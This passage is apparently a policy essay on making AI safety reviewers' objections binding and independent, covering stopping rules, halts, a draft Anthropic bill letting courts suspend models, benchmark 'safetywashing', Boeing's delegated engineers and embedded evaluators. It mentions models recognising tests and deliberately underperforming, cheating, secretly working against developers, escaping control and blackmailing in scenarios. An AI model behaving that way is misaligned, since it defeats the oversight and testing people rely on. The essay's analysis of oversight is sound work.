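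With these numbers, she could object to nearly 40 per cent of harmless models before the company would do better to ignore her. If the delay only halved the risk, the limit would be about 20 per cent. When the possible loss is this large, a reviewer can raise many false alarms and still be worth obeying. But no developer will release 1,000 comparable models, so the company will have to guess her false-alarm rate, and the product team will probably guess higher than she does.

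### Making the developer show that a model is safe

A technical judgement can bind without consensus if the developer loses whenever the evidence is inconclusive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for something close to this in June 2026. He wrote that frontier models should be tested and audited as aeroplanes are, and that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they miss high safety standards (reported in Turan, 2026).

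The main objection to making a contested technical judgement binding is that it gives the reviewer an arbitrary veto. Weinberg pointed out that no finite experiment can prove anything totally harmless, so a reviewer who is never satisfied can't lose the argument. He also noticed that unlikely accidents begin to seem plausible once people discuss them in public. By 1972 this had left American reactors "loaded down with safety system added to safety system", though he thought the extra attention to safety was an advantage overall.

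The reply is to limit what the developer has to prove. The company in the example would have to show that the chance of the loss is below 1 per cent, not that it is zero. The reviewer would have to say in writing which step of the developer's case fails and what evidence would repair it. The committee that reviewed the Fermi reactor did roughly this when it asked for particular experiments. If a reviewer can't describe any evidence that would satisfy her, an executive has good reason to overturn her refusal.

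She would still use judgement, but deciding whether a model has been shown to be safe is easier than deciding whether it is dangerous. When the tests are weak, two honest experts may disagree about the danger and still agree that nobody has shown the model to be safe.

A developer can also make the disagreement irrelevant by reducing the risk. Weinberg described how the argument over radiation from nuclear plants lost much of its force once manufacturers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth of the permitted dose or less. If better safeguards cut both reviewers' estimates tenfold, to 0.02 and 0.4 per cent, both would be below 1 per cent and the company could release the model, even though the reviewers would still disagree by a factor of 20.

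### Fixing the rule before the test

The company could instead agree in advance which result will stop a release, as researchers do when they set stopping boundaries for medical trials. Suppose that in March both reviewers and the product manager agree to delay the release if the model completes more than 3 of 20 simulated cyberattacks, and in June it completes 5. The rule then requires them to delay the release, even if they disagree about what the result means for the real world.

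The product team can game such a rule by arguing for easy tasks, training the model on similar ones until it refuses them, or repeating the test until the score is good. If the model recognises the test, it may perform below its ability even if no one at the company has cheated. The company would then learn very little from a score of 2 out of 20.

Outside testers can help prevent this by writing the tasks, keeping them secret and changing them for each model. The rule can specify which attempt counts, and it should specify what happens when a test doesn't work. If the testers find signs that the model recognised the test or cheated, the company could count the test as failed, which would give the product team a reason to prevent the problem. METR's usual scoring would be wrong for this purpose because it makes a cheating model look safer.

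A stopping rule can't cover a danger that nobody had thought of when it was written. A rule based on the tests OpenAI ran in April 2025, for example, would have allowed the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A reviewer who notices something strange therefore needs the power to stop a release regardless of its test scores.

### A short halt that only a named superior can lift

That power could be temporary. A reviewer could stop a release for two weeks on her own judgement, and one named executive could lift the halt early by signing a written explanation.

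People who disagree about the risk may still accept a short halt because it costs relatively little. In the example, a 20-week delay costs $200 million, so two weeks cost about $20 million. If two weeks are enough to find out whether the danger is real, the halt breaks even when the chance of the $20 billion loss is about 0.1 per cent. The optimistic reviewer thinks the chance is 0.2 per cent, so she should agree to the halt. If the investigation has only a one-in-four chance of detecting a real danger, the break-even chance rises to 0.4 per cent and she should oppose the halt. The power to halt is therefore most useful when the reviewer can say what she will do with the two weeks.

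This rule's weakness is that the executive may lift every halt. If he wants to launch, he will sign to lift the halt, and after a year of this he may stop reading what he signs. Even stronger rules have been waived repeatedly. Before the Challenger accident, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the booster seals, then waived it for six flights in a row, according to the presidential commission that investigated.

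Overriding a halt should therefore require more than a signature. The executive could have to identify a clear mistake in the reviewer's reasoning or state that he accepts the risk himself. The board could see every override and question him after the second or third. A determined chief executive could still override every halt, which would make the reviewer an adviser in practice. But the signed overrides would prove that this had happened, and outsiders cannot establish that about AI companies today.

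### Taking the evidence to a federal judge

The last way is to give the decision to an outside body, so that the people who profit from a release can't overrule those who object to it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) sets out several ways for the US government to block a dangerous model. In one of them, an agency would have to sue and ask a court to impose a penalty or restrict the model.

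Anthropic also suggested that the agency should be able to act only if the developer had committed one of four listed violations, and not on the agency's own assessment of the risk. Three of the violations concern missing reports or a poor evaluation. The fourth applies when the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluator finds a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. An evaluator's disputed judgement could therefore start a process that might end in a binding order, even though the evaluator couldn't stop the model herself.

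In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes its 37 pages. Outside evaluators would assess the largest developers' models every 180 days, and a federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains what the government would have to show:

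- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would then have to make the case to the judge. Only the judge could suspend a model. The court could also stop the developer from using a model internally, which matters because a dangerous model can do harm before its release.

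Suppose the Commerce Department brings the two reviewers from the example before the judge. The possible loss of $20 billion is far above the bill's limit. The department has to persuade the judge that the risk is real and imminent, but it doesn't have to prove that the loss will happen. One qualified witness puts the risk at 4 per cent and the other puts it at 0.2 per cent. If the judge can't decide between them, the department loses, because it carries the burden of proof.

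Critics of the draft objected to this burden in particular. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it might make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is now. The government restricted Fable 5 in June without going to a judge first, but the bill would bar other agencies from suspending a model. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft wouldn't replace the government's national security powers or export controls. If that is right, officials could still do what they did in June, and the bill would limit them less than it appears to.

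The strongest objection to using a court is that it may be too slow. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wants the government to stop the model first and argue afterwards, because some AI disasters would be permanent. A three-month lawsuit is no help if attackers can use the model in the first week. Cimino compared the proposal to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. thezvi replied that those are ordinary dangers, and that even for those, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer.

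His example also suggests an answer to his objection, since courts can act quickly when the law tells them to. Anthropic had suggested fast-tracked lawsuits in its June framework, along with provisional restrictions that would lapse unless a court upheld them. A bill could let officials halt a model for a week or two and require a judge to rule before the time ran out. Officials would soon have to defend the halt in court, and a mistaken one would cost the company at most two weeks of sales.

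A judge may also know very little about AI. Weinberg thought legal procedures were a poor way to settle purely scientific questions, because cross-examination tests whether a witness is honest and can't reliably show whether she is competent. He thought they were the best available way to settle trans-scientific questions, because opposing experts have to face each other, answer specific questions and admit where their evidence stops. By this reasoning, a judge shouldn't decide whether a test measured what its designers claimed, but she is better placed to decide whether the government has made its case when honest experts disagree about what the test implies.

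The nuclear reactor hearings Weinberg described, however, came after government specialists had spent a long time examining the design. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would do much of that work, and thezvi expects that an evaluator the company picked would often be the government's only source of information inside it. Hashim objects that the bill sets no standards or licensing for evaluators. Federal rules already let a judge appoint her own expert, but the expert would need access to the model and time to study it. Having the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, as Anthropic's June framework proposed, would be better than what the draft seems to propose.

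The case for a judge is strongest if you distrust the officials. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who thought the bill weaker in some important ways than its main rival, the FRONTIER Act, but said it might make sense to weaken the emergency power if a president could use it against a company he disliked. That was a practical concern for Anthropic, because the June restrictions kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market from 12 June until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Just Security noted that it wasn't clear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models, which a judge could have required it to explain.

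Anthropic also has a financial interest in making models harder to stop, since it is preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a reason to look closely at who carries the burden of proof, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Cimino accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that would override state laws, but has said only that it will keep discussing the burden on the Commerce Department.

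The bill is one of several competing proposals, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. A bipartisan group of senators had discussed the opposite arrangement in September, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. The government would block a model it considered unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in court. With the same two reviewers and the same undecided judge, the model would probably stay on the market under Anthropic's draft, but it would stay off the market under the senators' plan if the company had to prove the government wrong.

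## Whether AI safety staff are independent of the product teams

The people able to judge a frontier model largely have the same expertise as the people who build it, which raises doubts about whether AI safety staff are independent. But a reviewer can share other things with a product team, such as an employer, and expertise is probably the least harmful thing to share.

### Four kinds of overlap

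Reviewers who share the product team's knowledge are usually better at their job. OpenAI's testers noticed that GPT-4o felt off partly because they designed models themselves. Someone who has watched a training run go wrong knows that a model can learn to get high marks from its graders without doing the task.

Sharing the product team's work is more of a problem. A researcher who trained a model to refuse dangerous requests may also have to judge whether it refuses often enough. Even if she is honest, she may test mainly for the failures she tried to prevent.

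A safety staff member may also share the product team's employer and incentives. If she owns shares in the company and needs the executive who wants the launch to promote her, she has a reason to interpret the evidence as he does, even if she did not help build the model. The definition of independence covers only this overlap in employer and incentives.

Shared assumptions are the hardest overlap to notice. If everyone in the field believes that a certain test reveals dangerous abilities, a reviewer with a different employer will trust a misleading result just as readily. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous faults. The share that gets past both of them depends on whether they miss the same ones:

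share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of faults that each reviewer misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. If p is 10 per cent and r is 0, both reviewers miss 1 per cent of the faults. If r is 0.5, they both miss 5.5 per cent, and if r is 1, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed. A company's organisation chart shows whether two reviewers have different bosses, but not how correlated their misses are.

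People tend to learn assumptions along with methods, so shared knowledge can raise r too, but it is often still worth having. If a layperson misses 60 per cent of faults, and those misses are uncorrelated with the expert's, the two together would miss 6 per cent. That is slightly worse than two experts who share many blind spots.

### When safety work is also product work

Developers commonly teach a model to follow instructions by asking people to compare pairs of its answers. They train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the first model until it produces answers that the second scores highly. Customers want models that follow instructions. For example, an engineer who tells an AI agent to change one file wants it to leave the others alone, and so does a safety reviewer worried about agents exceeding their permissions.

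AI companies also treat instruction following as a safety matter. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI's tests included instruction following, scheming and resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. In its report, OpenAI also advertised that its new GPT-5 model had improved on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse. Customers would welcome at least the improvements on sycophancy and hallucination.

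A researcher who works on instruction following therefore works on both safety and the product. This helps her while the two goals align, because the product team will give her time and computing power. But people often prefer answers that flatter them, so training on their preferences can make a model sycophantic as well as obedient. OpenAI faced another such conflict, between persistence and obedience, with GPT-6.1 Astra.

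### Whether safety scores follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested in *Safetywashing* whether the most capable models also get the best safety scores, as they would if safety and product quality were the same thing. They calculated one capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. The score was the combination of results that varied most between models, and it captured about 71 per cent of the variation.

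The researchers then ranked the models on each safety benchmark and measured how closely that ranking matched the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. The results varied enormously:

| Safety benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
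|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks that people have found | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't repeat the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
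| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The first three safety benchmarks correlated with general ability at least as strongly as the capability tests correlated with one another, which was 67.5 per cent on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could train a bigger model, report its higher scores and call this progress on safety, a practice the researchers named safetywashing.

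An improvement can be real despite a high correlation, since a model with more knowledge may repeat fewer falsehoods, but the product team would probably have achieved it anyway. The negative correlations matter more for a reviewer's independence, because they show that she can measure something the product team's work wouldn't improve by itself. In 2024, better models flattered users more and had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

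Two 2026 studies of newer models found similarly mixed results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight as unreliable for ranking. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of the same safety topic. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability tests was strongly negative.

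One of their examples is BBQ, often the only bias test that developers report for a new commercial model. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ followed reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests.

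Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and neither tendency simply reflected general ability. Here the reviewer and the product manager do want different things, because refusing harmless requests annoys customers.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from one benchmark that asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. The official score correlated at 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records correctly recognised correlated with that test at only 0.16. A company could therefore make the benchmark look like a measure of safety or of knowledge by choosing which number to publish. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 real models on the official score.

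The same researchers found that more knowledgeable models completed more customer-service tasks but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Their samples were small, and they warn that an apparent trade-off among seven models disappeared when they included 18. But *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also describes preliminary evidence from several separate benchmarks that more capable models misbehave more without being told to.

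The 2024 finding has therefore held up for some kinds of safety test, but it doesn't show that safety work in general is just product work. When a product improves but its safety scores get worse, the reviewer has to report bad results about her colleagues' successful work, so it matters a great deal who decides her pay.

### Boeing's reviewers on Boeing's payroll

Boeing's reviewers have the detailed standards that AI safety staff lack, but they work for the company they review. Federal rules require an airliner's wing, for example, to carry 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that a new aircraft complies. It has far too few engineers to check every part, so it delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' employees.

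Boeing has held a broad delegation of this kind since 2009. A designated Boeing engineer might read the test report on a wing part and decide on the FAA's behalf whether the part complies. Boeing selects and pays these engineers, whom the FAA used to appoint individually. By the late 2010s, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and a few dozen people in an FAA office oversaw them. The argument for delegation is that the people who understand a Boeing wing best generally work at Boeing.

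Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, and a committee of the US House of Representatives later obtained the results. Of those who answered, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. When the FAA surveyed 32 of them in 2021, about a third described similar problems. The surveys show that written standards had not removed the pressure, but they recorded perceptions, and the second was very small, so they don't prove that anybody approved an unsafe part.

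Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and counter such a fault within about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The House committee reported that some of the designated employees knew about this test, and it found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about it.

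A reviewer employed by the government would have had less reason to keep quiet about the simulator. But the four-second assumption came from the FAA's guidance, so moving every designated engineer to the FAA would not have removed it.

Congress addressed both problems in December 2020. It gave the FAA the power to approve or reject each person Boeing chose and set penalties for supervisors who interfered with them. It also barred the FAA from delegating decisions about critical design features until the agency had checked assumptions about how pilots would react.

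In 2024 an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors.

Boeing could pressure its engineers even though they had engineering standards. University ethics boards have no comparable standards, but a federal rule stops universities from overturning a board's refusal. An AI company that found a good numerical limit for its models would therefore still need to protect whoever applied it from company pressure.

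### Protecting reviewers inside a company

A company could start by having people outside the product line pay and manage its reviewers. NASA did this with a headquarters fund and later by moving technical authority into its engineering departments. An AI company could give its safety staff a budget that only the board can cut, and let the board's safety committee write the head reviewer's appraisal.

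Even safety staff who are independent of the product teams may hold shares in the company, since AI companies often pay their staff partly in equity. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The same condition would probably disqualify most safety staff at any large AI company.

However, the shares may matter less than they seem to. Suppose a reviewer owns $5 million of shares in a company worth $1 trillion, and her refusal to approve a launch costs the company $200 million. She loses about $1,000. If the refusal frightened investors and the share price fell by 5 per cent, she would lose $250,000. Most refusals won't do that, so her manager's opinion of her is likely to influence her more.

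Protecting reviewers' careers is harder, because a company can usually find another reason to dismiss someone. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Balesni also said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If he is right, the dismissals have made safety staff less useful as a source of warnings, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing the three.

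The board's safety committee could review any dismissal of a safety reviewer before it took effect. That wouldn't help much if the committee heard only management's side, so the reviewer would need the right to present her case directly.

Rotation helps keep reviewers from becoming too familiar with the work they review. US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years, and an AI company could likewise move reviewers between models so that nobody spends years defending the same tests. Moving people between safety and product teams would spread knowledge, but a reviewer might then expect to work next year for the manager whose launch she is judging. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods when people move between industry and auditing, in either direction. The field is so small that a long cooling-off period would exclude many of the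 people best able to do the work.

### The evaluators who moved in

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators inside Anthropic, with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason, which is that outsiders usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release, whereas problems such as the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development.

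Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture fails that test, and it could lose other revenue by offending Anthropic, however good its evaluators are.

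Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that as of 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, but evidence about a model's risk can also be a trade secret.

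On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
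| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, where METR had proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with nothing published about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

This is much less access than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few employees are likely to make contact this way after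 October's dismissals. OpenAI responded that embedded evaluation had no standards yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

thezvi welcomed the agreements as a start but pointed out that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An evaluator who could check that might have found out who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

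Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The one useful protection is that if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, so readers would at least know where to be suspicious.

Neither company has announced that its embedded evaluators can delay a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings carry little weight in decisions. For now, these evaluators, like the reactor committee after 1957, have no veto but some ability to embarrass anyone who ignores them.

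### Outsiders from the same profession

According to Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, most researchers capable of evaluating frontier models work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Researchers also move in both directions between AI companies and outside evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Balesni worked at Apollo before he joined OpenAI.

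An evaluator who may want a job at OpenAI next year has a reason to soften her criticism of the company. She has probably also learned the profession's assumptions about which dangers matter and how to test for them. Changing her employer removes one overlap with the developer but doesn't change those assumptions, just as Boeing's engineers would have kept theirs if they had been moved to the FAA.

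Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, are more optimistic. They think organisations such as METR and Apollo already have much of the necessary expertise, and that a law requiring independent verification would create a market for more. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of scheme. They are probably right that steady demand would attract people. But they use Boeing as an example of a company that wouldn't be alone in judging whether its aircraft was ready to fly, and don't mention that Boeing's employees make many of the FAA's findings.

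Funding is easier to separate from AI developers than staff are. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it is unlikely to need any one developer's fees. It has long acknowledged, for example in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that developers gave it compute credits and access to models. Philanthropists can replace the credits, but only a developer can provide access to its unreleased models. If an evaluator publishes harsh findings, the developer may offer it a narrower agreement next time, or none.

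Protecting the companies' trade secrets could make this dependence worse. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An evaluator with only one client would have more to lose by offending it.

Some outside monitoring needs no permission from developers. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose collecting public records, such as conversations users have posted and signs of unexpected network connections, to detect AI systems that escape human control. They consider providing steady funding from outside the industry the most valuable step. These monitors could criticise a developer without losing access, but they would rarely see a problem before the model was in use.

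Rivals can also check each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. A competitor has the knowledge to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them. But it may be lenient because its own models will be checked in return, and it probably shares many of the same ideas about what to look for.

### When the company's own model is the judge

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figures came from its R&D Automation Index, and Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. If the models that rated the work were trained similarly to those that did it, the ratings may not be independent, even though the models have no salary at stake.

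A constant error in the ratings can't explain the increase. If Claude had wrongly credited itself, rather than a person, with leading more than about 1 per cent of tasks, February's figure would have been higher than it was. If its error rate was the same in August, Claude must have led at least 25 per cent of the work by Anthropic's definition.

But the error may have grown. By August Claude was presumably writing more of the records of who did what, and a rater that reasons similarly might find those records unusually convincing. It is hard to guess whether Anthropic would prefer a higher or lower number, since a high one may both attract investors and alarm regulators.

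Some evidence suggests that the choice of judge affects a result. Desai and colleagues compared how benchmarks ranked models and found that test format and scoring predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as topic did. Benchmarks that used an AI model as the judge mostly clustered together, whatever they were supposed to measure. The AI monitor that can stop training at OpenAI raises the same concern if it shares the blind spots of the models it watches.

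Anthropic could check its index by asking people to rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers. An outside evaluator should choose the sample. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined an earlier set of Anthropic's claims about automated research. The reviewers saw passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of its internal review, and its answers to more than two dozen questions. Although this was far more than the public gets, all of it came from Anthropic.
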